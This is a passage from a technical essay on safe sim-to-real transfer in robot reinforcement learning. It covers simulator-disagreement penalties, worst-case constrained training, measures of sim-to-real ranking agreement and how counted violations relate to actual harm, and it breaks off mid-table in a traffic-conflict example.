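The result depends heavily on $L_C$. If the state includes the robot's position in metres, $L_C = 1$ means that moving the robot by a metre never changes its expected future cost by more than 1. That may be true in the middle of a carpet, but at the top of a staircase, moving 10 cm could make a difference of 20 violations. $L_C$ would then have to be at least 200, and the error term would be at least 198, more than the largest possible cost. If a yes-or-no penalty makes the cost jump from 0 to 1 at an exact position, an arbitrarily small movement across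 it changes the total by about 1, so in general no finite $L_C$ exists. Yet As and colleagues assume a finite $L_C$, and several of their tests use yes-or-no penalties.

### Why averaging over simulators can understate real cost

Developers rarely know the friction of a customer's floor, so they train the policy in many simulators with different settings. This method, called *domain randomisation*, is the standard way to prepare a policy trained in simulation for real hardware. To add a safety constraint, developers require the average cost across all the simulators to stay within the limit.

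A policy can meet a cost limit on average across many simulated worlds but exceed it in the one real world where the robot runs. Suppose the policy has a cost of 0 on nine simulated floors and 20 on the most slippery one. Its average cost is 2, well within a limit of 5, but a customer whose floor is that slippery gets a robot with a cost of 20.

Simulation can understate the real cost even when averaging across simulators plays no part. In a small example from As and colleagues, all the simulators are identical. The robot chooses between two actions, then ends up permanently in one of two states. One state gives a reward and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. The probability of reaching the costly state is 51% for the first action and 50% for the second in every simulator, but 52% and 51% in reality. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first action has a cost of 50.49 in simulation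 and 51.48 in reality. If the limit is 50.49, training picks the first action because it earns more reward, and the real robot exceeds the limit by 0.99. The bound equals this excess exactly. $L_C$ is 100, but the average distance is only 0.0001 because the error occurs only at the first step.

Training over a wider range of physics settings does not necessarily help. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a throttle setting that varied between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to between 0.1 and 0.9. The car broke the limit in the test simulator every time. The test simulator modelled the forces between the tyres and the ground, which the training simulators left out, and varying the throttle setting could not make up for that omission. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning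 Policies* that wide ranges also tend to produce robust but inefficient policies.

### How SPiDR works

If a developer could calculate the error term in the bound, adding it to the cost during training would guarantee a safe transfer. The term depends on the real dynamics, though, which the developer doesn't know. SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, replaces it with a quantity that a computer can measure in simulation, namely how much the simulators disagree with one another. It adds a few operations to ordinary domain randomisation:

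1. Draw many simulators at random from the chosen range of settings, and run the policy in each of them.
2. At every step, give the current state and action to $n$ additional simulators, and record the next state that each one predicts.
3. For each component of the state, such as a position or a speed, calculate the variance of the predictions. Add the variances together to get the disagreement $u(s,a)$.
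4. Replace the cost $c(s,a)$ with $c(s,a) + \lambda\,u(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ is a *pessimism weight* that the developer chooses.
5. Train the policy with any standard method for constrained problems, so that the average of this larger cost stays within the limit $d$.

The policy then learns to avoid situations where small differences in physics have large effects. With a pole balanced on a moving cart, for example, disagreement was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a slight change in force decides which way it falls. In three simulated walking tasks, eight additional simulators were enough to keep the policy within the limit, and using 32 slowed training only slightly.

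A simpler precaution would be to train with a stricter limit. To test this on a real remote-controlled race car, As and colleagues lowered the limit in simulation first to 7.5 and then to 0. The real cost fell but stayed too high. At 0, the training algorithm could not find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. A stricter limit also makes the robot equally cautious everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

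### The race car and the quadruped

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real robots after training only in simulation. The race car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving a marked area. Its cost for hitting an obstacle was its kinetic energy, so a fast crash counted for more than a gentle touch. The other robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at each time step when any joint came too close to the end of its range, because its legs can then strike each other and cause a fall or damage the hardware.

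| Robot | Real trials per policy | Plain domain randomisation | SPiDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race car | 5 | Within the limit in simulation, far above it on hardware | Within the limit in both |
| Unitree Go1 | 10 | Within the limit in simulation, far above it on hardware | Within the limit in both |

The extra caution did not make the robots much worse at their tasks. The car did better with SPiDR, because with plain domain randomisation it drove fast and often overshot the target. The quadruped performed about as well with either method. The same contrast in safety appeared when As and colleagues repeated the quadruped test with a different learning algorithm. With a rival method called RAMU, the robot followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, but RAMU had trained in a single simulator without randomisation, which put it at a disadvantage.

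These trials are good evidence that a policy can meet a cost limit in simulation and far exceed it on hardware, but weaker evidence that SPiDR will keep other robots within their limits. Five or ten trials would probably miss a rare, high-cost failure. Also, the quadruped's cost measured joint angles, so a fall with the joints well inside their range would not have raised it.

### Errors that every simulator shares

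SPiDR's safety theorem holds if the penalty is at least as large as the true error term. Disagreement among simulators cannot establish this, because it does not measure errors they all share. In the two-action example, the simulators are identical, so their measured disagreement, about 0.25 for both actions, comes purely from randomness in the next state. It would be the same if the simulators were perfectly accurate. A large enough $\lambda$ would still stop the robot from choosing the riskier action, but only by making it more cautious about everything.

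Simulations often share errors because developers usually vary settings within one physics engine. If the engine lets a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, as the indoor simulator Habitat did, varying the robot's mass will not reveal the mistake.

As and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their theory. They prove that, with high probability,

$$\max_{\xi} D_W(p_\xi, p^\star)(s,a) \;\le\; C_1\,u(s,a) + C_2\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}} + \frac{C_4}{n},$$

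where $C_1$ to $C_4$ are roughly constant. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far both the real dynamics and any single simulator can be from the average of the simulators, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The last two terms shrink as the developer adds simulators, but $C_2\,\varepsilon$ does not, and nobody can determine $\varepsilon$ without real data. If reality can produce a next state to which the simulators give no probability at all, such as a wheel coming off, then the divergence is infinite and the bound fails. The proof also assumes that the predicted next states always have some minimum spread. Slides that As and colleagues made about the method describe disagreement more modestly, as "a good heuristic".

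Disagreement among simulators is sometimes a good heuristic even for errors they all share. When the training simulators left out tyre forces, SPiDR was the only method tested that kept the simulated race car within its limit. This is probably because tyre forces matter most when the car is moving fast, which is also when different throttle settings lead to very different next states. Disagreement might not help a household robot with a glass table, because its simulators could all wrongly predict that the table will hold.

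The choice of $\lambda$ is the other weak point. The disagreement $u$ is a sum of variances, so its size depends on the units. Recording joint angles in degrees instead of radians would multiply their variances by about 3,300. As and colleagues suggest starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost itself. The developer then lowers $\lambda$ in trials on the real robot until the real cost is close to the limit. If the starting value is high enough, the first real run will be safe, but the developer cannot confirm in simulation that it is high enough.

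Tangri and Calliess followed much the same procedure in three simulated tasks, using separate simulators with altered physics to play the part of the real world:

| Task | Suggested starting $\lambda$ | Value used after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity (running below a speed limit) | 7 | 0.1 |
| PointGoal (navigating around hazards) | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| IcyLake (crossing a frozen lake) | 120 | 5 |

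On the lake, no policy could meet the limit with a starting value of 120. After tuning, SPiDR stayed within the limit in all three tasks, but Tangri and Calliess had chosen each value partly by checking which ones stayed within the limit in the target environment. They also note that the guarantee covers the training procedure, not the particular policy a developer is about to release. Their own method uses real data to certify each policy before release.

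### Planning for the worst case

Robust constrained methods replace the average over simulators with the worst one. The developer specifies a set $U$ of possible dynamics and requires

$$\max_{p \in U} C_p(\pi) \le d.$$

If the real dynamics are in $U$, the real cost is within the limit, and this guarantee requires no pessimism weight or Lipschitz constant. The policy with a cost of 0 on nine floors and 20 on the tenth would fail this test. In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens and Nitanda (2025) find policies that pass by training the robot alongside an adversary, which adjusts the dynamics within $U$ to make the robot perform as badly as possible.

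These methods are harder to run. Many developers enforce a cost limit with a Lagrange multiplier, as in the household robot experiment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) explains that strong duality, the mathematical property this technique relies on, can fail in the worst-case problem, so the technique may miss policies that meet the limit. The paper's alternative updates the policy directly, without a multiplier.

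Worst-case training can also make a robot too cautious to be of much use. For example, a policy that has to be safe on wet ice will move very slowly on dry carpet. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes a compromise that averages over only a chosen fraction of the possible dynamics, giving up part of the worst-case guarantee for better performance.

Another option is to have the robot estimate the physical conditions it is operating in. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) train a network to infer these conditions from the robot's recent experience. The policy is cautious at first and becomes less cautious as the estimate improves. Han and Feng show that the real cost is at most the limit plus a Lipschitz constant times the error in the estimate. This bound is most useful after the robot has collected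 some real experience, so a developer still has to worry about the first few minutes.

All of these guarantees depend on an assumption about reality that can't be checked in simulation. Worst-case methods assume that the real dynamics lie in $U$, but a shared error can put them outside it. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) reports that earlier work on safe transfer needed the new environment to preserve all the dynamics that matter for safety. Its own method tolerates some change by making the policy robust before transfer, but still needs a milder assumption. Josifovski and colleagues stress that wear, temperature and lighting change a robot's behaviour over time, so an assumption that is true on the first day can later become false. They continue to train the policy on the real robot arm after deployment, with a stricter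 safety limit than in simulation.

### Average cost and never leaving a safe set

For many hazards, such as a staircase, people want a guarantee that the robot will, with high probability, stay in a *safe set* of states for the whole run. A limit on average cost doesn't provide this. Suppose a robot has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, meaning that it leaves the safe set, at each step. Over 1,000 steps it averages one violation, which might be well within a cost limit of 5, but it has a 63% chance of at least one.

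A very low limit on average cost restricts the chance that a run contains a violation. If a robot averages at most 0.05 violations per run, at most 5% of runs can contain one. This bound doesn't hold when the cost is discounted. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that was certain to fall down the stairs at step 300, and had no other violations, would have a discounted cost of only 0.049, which is still under the 0.05 limit.

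Small errors in the physics also affect guarantees about average cost differently from guarantees about the probability of staying safe. A robot that always stops 1 cm from the top step in simulation has no violations there. If its real brakes need 2 cm more, it goes over the edge every time. The average cost may rise by only one violation per run, while the probability of staying safe falls from 1 to 0.

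Random variation alone can have a similar effect. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, tested an obstacle-avoiding controller for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The earlier method used to design the controller allowed for differences between a simple model and a detailed simulator but assumed that the simulator had no randomness. With realistic randomness, 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point ended in a collision. They propose a bound on the difference between the model and the simulator's average behaviour that varies with the robot's state and the control input, so the controller can be conservative only where the model is poor. They assume that the simulator closely matches reality, so their guarantee covers the transfer from the simple model to the simulator but not from the simulator to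 hardware.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) bound the probability of staying safe directly in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*. They consider a drone whose policy learns in a simplified model in which the drone tilts instantly to any angle the policy requests. In the full model, a separate controller has to bring the drone to that angle, which takes time. The probability that the drone stays in the safe set throughout the flight is at least

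$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D).$$

Here $\delta$ is the limit on the expected undiscounted number of unsafe steps in the simplified model, and $e_0$ is the initial difference between the requested and actual tilt. About a fraction $\alpha$ of that difference remains after each step, and $\beta$ measures how much a new request adds to it. $D$ is the total amount by which the requests change during the flight, and $L$ measures how much an error in tilt changes the probabilities of the drone's next position and speed.

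If $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $e_0 = 0$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $D = 1$, the drone stays safe with a probability of at least 77.5%. If it flies five times as long and steers at the same rate, $D$ rises to 5 and the bound falls below zero, so it no longer guarantees anything. An engineer can improve the bound by using a faster controller, which lowers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, or a policy that changes its commands less often, which lowers $D$.

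Rabiei and colleagues checked the pattern in simulation, flying the drone from 100 starting conditions for each controller setting. The drone left the safe set only with slow, poorly damped controllers, which also had the largest tilt errors. The test supports the link between tracking and safety but not the exact guarantee, because the training used a weaker limit than the theorem requires. The theorem limits the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.025. The training divided a discounted count of unsafe steps by the length of the run, which limits their share to about 2.5%, so a 200-step flight could contain five unsafe steps and still comply.

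## Whether simulators rank robot policies correctly

Bounds like these are often too loose to distinguish between the policies a developer is considering, so robotics researchers also test simulators by running the same policies in simulation and on hardware and checking whether the scores agree. Nearly all of these experiments measure task success, the share of runs in which the robot does what it was told, and very few measure safety.

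### Two measures of agreement

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, argued that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by whether the method that wins in simulation also wins on a robot, and not by how realistic it looks. They proposed the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC). If policy $i$ has an average score of $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ on hardware, it is the ordinary Pearson correlation across policies:

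$$\mathrm{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(r_i-\bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2\,\sum_i (r_i-\bar{r})^2}}.$$

The levels do not have to match. A simulator that halves every success rate still has a coefficient of 1.

In 2024, Li, Hsu and colleagues, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, pointed out two weaknesses. The coefficient penalises a simulator that puts the policies in the right order but not on a straight line. It also swings widely with small measurement errors when the policies perform about equally well. They added a second measure, the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy $i$, it takes all the policies $j$ that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to $i$, finds the largest real gap among them, and averages these gaps over the $n$ policies:

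$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |r_i-r_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(s_i<s_j)\neq(r_i<r_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the order is wrong and 0 if it is right, so a perfect ranking has an MMRV of 0.

The two measures can disagree about which simulator is better. Here are three policies and two made-up simulators:

| | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
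| Policy B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Policy C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| SRCC | | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| MMRV | | 0.033 | 0 |

Simulator 1 has a nearly perfect correlation because it gives C a low score, but it ranks B above A. The real performance of A and B differs by 0.05, so the MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3. Simulator 2 ranks all three policies correctly despite its lower correlation.

The SRCC can also be written in terms of differences between policies:

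$$\mathrm{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} (s_i-s_j)(r_i-r_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} (s_i-s_j)^2\,\sum_{i<j} (r_i-r_j)^2}}.$$

Each sum over pairs is $n$ times the matching sum in the first formula, so the factors of $n$ cancel. For Simulator 1, the pairs AB, AC and BC contribute −0.0025, 0.2000 and 0.2025 to the numerator. Dividing their total, 0.40, by $\sqrt{0.365 \times 0.455}$ gives 0.98 again.

Each pair of policies gives one effect on the simulated score and one on the real score, so the coefficient is a form of trial-level association, with real performance as the outcome instead of harm. But the pairs are not independent, because the differences between A and C and between B and C determine the difference between A and B. Nine policies make 36 pairs but only eight independent differences, and one very bad policy affects eight pairs at once.

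### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues used Habitat, an indoor simulator, and LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot receives the distance and direction of a goal and has to stop within 20 cm of it in at most 200 steps. They trained nine policies entirely in simulation, varying the sensors (a colour camera, a depth camera, or depth estimated from colour images) and the simulator settings.

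For the test, the researchers put cardboard obstacles in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, in three layouts of increasing difficulty. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat, so the real and simulated rooms had the same shape. They ran each of the nine policies three times on five routes in every layout, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about six minutes each, or about 40.5 hours in total.

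The first test used settings close to those of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition held entirely in simulation. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Eight of the nine policies succeeded in almost every simulated run, although their real success rates varied widely. A second score, which also rewards short paths, had a correlation of 0.603, but the simulator still ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

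The main problem was how the simulator handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, a common default in simulators and video games because it makes steering smooth for people. The policies had learned to exploit this by driving into walls to take shortcuts. Habitat then measured each slide as a straight line, so some measured paths were shorter than the shortest possible route. The real robot can't slide this way because its bump sensors stop it on contact.

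Kadian and colleagues then tested the same nine policies with sliding on and off, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best of these 22 settings had no sliding and no random error. With that setting, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell to five. The same policy had the best path score on hardware and in simulation. The simulated tests took less than a minute.

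The correlation of 0.844 is imprecise because it comes from only nine policies. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, and at 0.41 simulated success would account for only 17% of the variation in real success. The interval also assumes that the researchers fixed the simulator's settings in advance, but they picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and the same room. With new policies in a new building, the same settings would therefore probably give a somewhat lower correlation.

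I still expect most of the improvement to be real, because a real LoCoBot cannot slide. Setting movement error to zero is less convincing, since real robots do move imprecisely, and Kadian and colleagues suspected that their model of those errors was wrong. The result also does not depend on one bad policy. Removing the policy that did worst on hardware lowers the correlation for the path score only to about 0.83.

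Every slide began with a collision, so this was a safety failure as well as a ranking failure. Collisions did not directly lower either score, though a run ended after more than 40 of them to protect the robot. The study did not compare collision counts in simulation and reality. The simulated count might have identified the wall-sliding policies even with sliding enabled, or it might have ranked them as badly as simulated success did.

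### Newer paired evaluations

Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot-arm policies trained on real data. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and adjusted the simulated arm until it moved like the real one. Across six policies for one robot, the correlation averaged 0.924 and the MMRV 0.056. Averaging over scenes with randomised lighting and textures gave a lower correlation (0.778) and a higher MMRV (0.143), because unfamiliar visuals easily disrupted some policies.

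SIMPLER has been less reliable outside its original tests. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared its scores for five policies with published real results and found a Kendall's tau of 0.60, which means 8 of 10 pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, recalculated correlations over every combination of policy and task. They were between 0.83 and 0.94 on SIMPLER's own data, but 0.45 against real trials from the later AutoEval project. In the AutoEval comparison, SIMPLER's scores still identified the policy with the best real average. But using them to choose a policy for each task separately gave success rates that averaged 41.5 percentage points below those of the best choices.

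Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* replaced the physics engine with a video generator. The Veo model receives the first camera images and the robot's planned movements, and generates video of what would happen next. The policy reacts to this video as if it came from the robot's cameras. The study covered eight versions of one policy for a two-armed robot and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each eight-second video showed success. The researchers ran more than 1,600 real trials overall and found that Veo ranked the versions accurately in familiar scenes, but its predicted success rates were too low.

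They also changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object to pick up. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that new objects would reduce performance the most and soft toys the least. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, but with so few kinds of change, the 95% interval for the correlation includes zero. These figures cover only one policy, so they do not show whether Veo ranks policies correctly. A separate comparison of five policies found strong correlations for the cloth and the toys. New objects were harder to assess because every policy did badly with them.

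Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, built simulated scenes automatically from a video of the real one. They tested five existing policies on four easier tasks, and three policies with extra training on three harder tasks. The correlation averaged 0.911 and the MMRV 0.018. Two of the seven tasks show how a good ranking can go with poor predictions of the actual success rates:

| Policy | Stacking dishes: real | Simulated | Cup in bowl: real | Simulated |
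|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% | 88% | 56% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% | 100% | 92% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | 68% | 40% |
| GR00T N1.7 | not tested | not tested | 92% | 92% |
| DreamZero | not tested | not tested | 100% | 92% |
| SRCC | | 0.88 | | 0.91 |

The 34% for π0 would be a poor forecast of its real performance, since it never failed at stacking dishes on hardware. Each correlation for the harder tasks is also weak evidence on its own, because three policies would reach a correlation of 0.88 or more about one time in six even if simulated and real scores were unrelated. Seven tasks with correlations between 0.81 and 0.995 are much stronger evidence together, although the same policies appear in several of them.

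The choice of simulator mattered a great deal. When Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same policies in PolaRiS, a rival simulator, the correlation for the cup task was −0.40. All three policies scored zero on a task about throwing away rubbish, so the correlation for that task was undefined. PolaRiS works better if developers first briefly train each policy on PolaRiS's simulated images, but Ranawaka and colleagues did not do this.

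Other recent results are mostly encouraging. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a video simulator called RoboWorld reached a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard across eight policies. Even the lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.94. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports predicted success rates within 2.4 percentage points of the real ones on average, over 90 matched sessions, so some learned simulators now predict success rates accurately as well as rankings. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, with slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality, the opposite of Veo's bias. Real-world checks can be very small. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a large simulated benchmark, checked its ranking against real results for three policies on one task.

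Combining tasks in one correlation can also hide ranking errors. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlation over 16 combinations of method and task. Suppose two policies really succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 10% on a hard one. A simulator that estimates 80% and 90% on the easy task, and 10% and 20% on the hard one, ranks the policies wrongly on both. The correlation over the four combinations is still 0.96, because the simulated success rates, like the real ones, are much higher on the easy task. *H2RBench* also reports the MMRV, calculated within each task, which would reveal these errors.

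### What a high correlation guarantees

A developer wants to know how much real performance they could lose by trusting the simulator's choice. Viola worked out the worst case. If a simulator has a correlation of $r$ with reality across $K$ policies, picking its favourite on each task can lose at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K(1-r^2)}{2}}$$

on average. With five policies and a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.69, so the formula rules out only losses of more than 69 percentage points. Viola examined 51 correlations from eleven robotics papers and found that none of them guarantees a choice within five points of the best. The highest, 0.995, still leaves room for a loss of 14.4 points.

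The correlation gives a weak guarantee because it depends on squared errors. Swapping two policies with similar scores adds little squared error, but the developer loses the whole gap between them. The MMRV measures those gaps directly, so its guarantee is usually much tighter. The loss is at most $K$ times the MMRV, or half that if no task has a tie for first place in simulation. In SimFoundry's cup task, three policies tied for first place in simulation with 92%. With $K = 5$ policies and an MMRV of 0.016, a developer could lose at most 8 points, and choosing GR00T N1.7 from the tied policies would lose exactly that much.

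These are worst cases, and Viola notes that they include patterns of error no real simulator would produce. On SIMPLER's main set of tasks for the Google robot, the actual loss was only 1.7 points per task when choosing among all six policies, some of which were easy to rule out. With the least favourable pair of policies on each task, the loss was 14.2 points. A developer deciding whether to replace a policy with its successor is choosing between only two policies, which will often perform similarly.

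The real trials also limit these guarantees. Viola looked at four real experiments with known numbers of trials and found that even a perfect simulator could not guarantee a choice within five points of the best policy on any of the full sets of tasks, if each true success rate could be anywhere in its 95% interval. New policies, which developers most want to rank, add another difficulty. Without assumptions about how a simulator's errors behave, a study needs at least 19 policies to reliably give an informative 95% guarantee for a choice that includes a new one, and none of the robotics papers had more than eight.

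### Unsafe acts predicted by Veo

The Veo study also used its simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. The researchers generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, and used a language model to keep only those where the danger depended on both. They ran one policy in these simulated scenes. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. When the researchers staged these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

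This is a useful way to find problems, because it would be irresponsible to search for them with a real robot and a real hand. However, the published examples are selected cases in which the simulator predicted something unsafe. The study has no matching set of scenes predicted to be safe, so nobody can tell how many hazards the simulator missed. Suppose the policy would behave dangerously in 20 out of 100 scenes, and the simulator correctly identifies 8 of them with no false alarms. Every prediction the researchers replicate will come true, even though the simulator missed 12 dangerous scenes.

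To estimate how many hazards a simulator misses, a developer would have to run real tests on randomly chosen scenes that the simulator had cleared. If 59 such scenes all proved safe, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the cleared scenes were dangerous. Ranking policies by safety would require repeating these tests for each policy, since the simulator might miss more hazards with one than with another.

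Veo's simulations probably miss some harms. The model had trouble simulating contact between objects, particularly small ones, and sometimes made an object appear from nowhere. Its eight-second videos are also too short to show delayed consequences, such as the robot knocking a cup off a table a minute after leaving it near the edge.

### Why success says little about violations

A simulator can predict success well and violations badly because the two depend on different details. Getting a cup into a bowl depends mostly on finding and gripping the cup, but whether the robot knocks over a glass on the way depends on the exact path of its elbow, how stable the glass is and how hard they touch. A single wrong rule about contact can also make simulated success misleading, as Habitat's treatment of collisions shows, but many contact errors would leave success unchanged.

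Simulated and real success can correlate strongly across policies even when simulated and real violations do not. Suppose that simulated and real success correlate at 0.9, and that policies with more success tend to have fewer violations, with a correlation of −0.5 both in simulation and in reality. Three quarters of the variation in violations is then unrelated to success. Depending on how this remaining variation correlates between simulation and reality, the correlation between simulated and real violations could be anything from about −0.5 to 0.97.

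Rare violations are also harder to measure. Telling a policy with a 40% success rate from one with 60% takes about 95 real runs of each, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling a 1% violation rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 runs of each. An experiment with 30 runs per policy can therefore show a strong correlation for success but miss one for rare violations, even if the simulator is excellent.

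The most direct evidence comes from the comparison by Peng and colleagues, in which the correlation was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the violation rate. Rare events do not explain that gap, because violations on hardware were common. Their raw counts show where the agreement broke down. Each entry gives the number of runs with a violation, out of 30 in simulation and 30 on the real arm:

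| Scenes | π0.5: simulated, real | π0: simulated, real | GR00T N1.6: simulated, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered table, as in training | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Cluttered table, changed | 0, 17 | 0, 20 | 0, 16 |
| Drawer, as in training | 6, 4 | 9, 4 | 12, 21 |
| Drawer, changed | 4, 19 | 6, 14 | 9, 4 |

On the cluttered table, the robot had to fetch an object from among crockery without dropping or toppling anything. In the changed scenes, where the target looked different or the objects had moved, the simulator recorded no violations in 90 runs, while the operator recorded 53 in 90 runs on hardware. The simulator also recorded none in the full benchmark's more than 5,000 cluttered-table runs, which covered seven policies. Because it gave every policy the same score, it couldn't rank them, much as Habitat couldn't when nearly every policy succeeded.

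In the drawer task, the simulator did produce different violation rates for the three policies. It correctly identified GR00T as the least safe in the original scene, but in the changed scenes it ranked the policies in exactly the reverse order, with an MMRV of 0.44. A developer who chose the policy with the fewest simulated violations in those scenes would have picked π0.5, which had a violation in 63% of its real runs, over GR00T, which had one in 13%. However, GR00T completed the task in only 3 of those 30 runs, so it was hardly a better policy overall.

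I would not conclude from this result that simulators in general cannot rank policies by safety. The experiment had only one physical scene for each task, and a person, not the software, judged the real runs. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.09 would run from about −0.5 to 0.6 even if the twelve combinations were independent, which they are not. But the same runs produced a strong correlation for success, so a high figure for success does not guarantee a high one for violations.

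Other hardware tests compare only two policies at a time. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on all their simulated demonstrations and another on only those with little simulated damage. On a real arm, the first often spilled water on a laptop or pushed a fragile bottle off a shelf, while the second behaved more safely. In this case, less simulated damage went with safer real behaviour. SPiDR's race car and quadruped trials are less reassuring, because the simulated costs did not indicate that the ordinary policy would exceed its limit on hardware.

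A better test would use more policies and have the same software judge violations in both settings, for example by tracking objects with cameras. With 14 policies, an observed correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval starting at about 0.7. Researchers would need to calculate the correlation separately for each task and also report the MMRV for violations. They should include policies with similar success rates, to test whether the simulator can be used to choose the safer of two competent policies and not only to identify incompetent ones.

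## From counted violations to actual damage and injury

Even if simulated cost always equalled real cost, a policy with fewer violations could do more harm, because some violations are far worse than others and some harm involves no counted violation at all. Let $N_k$ be the number of violations of type $k$, $w_k$ the average harm that one of them does, and $U$ the harm from everything the cost does not count. Total harm is then

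$$H = \sum_k w_k N_k + U.$$

A cost of 1 per violation sets every $w_k$ to 1 and leaves out $U$.

### Severity weights

These are invented results for two policies over the same number of runs:

| Event | Harm per event | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graze | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Hard knock | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Crushing impact | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total violations** | | 34 | 15 |
| **Total harm** | | 70 | 250 |

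Policy B has less than half as many violations as policy A but does more than three times as much harm. The weight of 200 is a guess, but policy B is more harmful as long as one crushing impact is worse than 20 grazes, because it has 20 fewer grazes and one more crushing impact.

A developer can compare two policies without weights if one has no more violations than the other in any category. The categories have to be narrow, as the types of scene did in the hot-stove example. For instance, "collision with a chair" is too broad if one policy drives twice as fast as the other.

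*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) also criticises total cost for treating a few severe events like many mild ones. It proposes a metric based on how long violations last. The metric divides each run's longest unbroken series of unsafe steps by the length of the run. It then takes the highest value in each batch of training runs and averages these values over the batches. In the paper's illustration, two runs have similar total costs, but the longest series is 8 steps in one and 3 in the other. If both runs last 50 steps, they score 0.16 and 0.06.

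This helps when harm grows with time, as when a gripper keeps squeezing someone's hand. But like a plain violation count, it penalises a long, light touch more than a single violent impact.

### Traffic conflicts and crashes at 83 intersections

Road safety engineers have worked on this problem since the late 1960s. It may take several years of crash records to tell whether an intersection is dangerous, so engineers also count *traffic conflicts*, situations in which two road users will probably collide unless one of them takes evasive action. A common measure is the *time to collision*, the time before two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their course and speed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary car 10 metres ahead has a time to collision of one second.

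The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) presents software that finds conflicts in simulated traffic. The software reads the position of every vehicle about ten times a second and records a conflict when the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds or less. It classifies each conflict as rear-end, lane-change or crossing. Crossing conflicts include those between a left-turning car and oncoming traffic.

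To validate the software, the researchers modelled 83 four-way intersections with traffic lights in British Columbia, Canada, in the traffic simulator VISSIM. They simulated the morning peak hour five times at each intersection and compared the simulated conflicts with at least three years of insurance crash records. This comparison tests both steps at once, from simulated to real conflicts and from real conflicts to crashes.

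The best-fitting curve was

$$\text{crashes per year} = 0.119 \times (\text{conflicts per hour})^{1.419},$$

with an R-squared of 0.41. A simpler model, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of both quantities, had an R-squared of 0.27. According to the curve, an intersection with twice as many conflicts as another has about 2.7 times as many crashes.

The types of conflict did not match the types of crash:

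| Type | Conflicts per hour | Share of conflicts | Crashes per year | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
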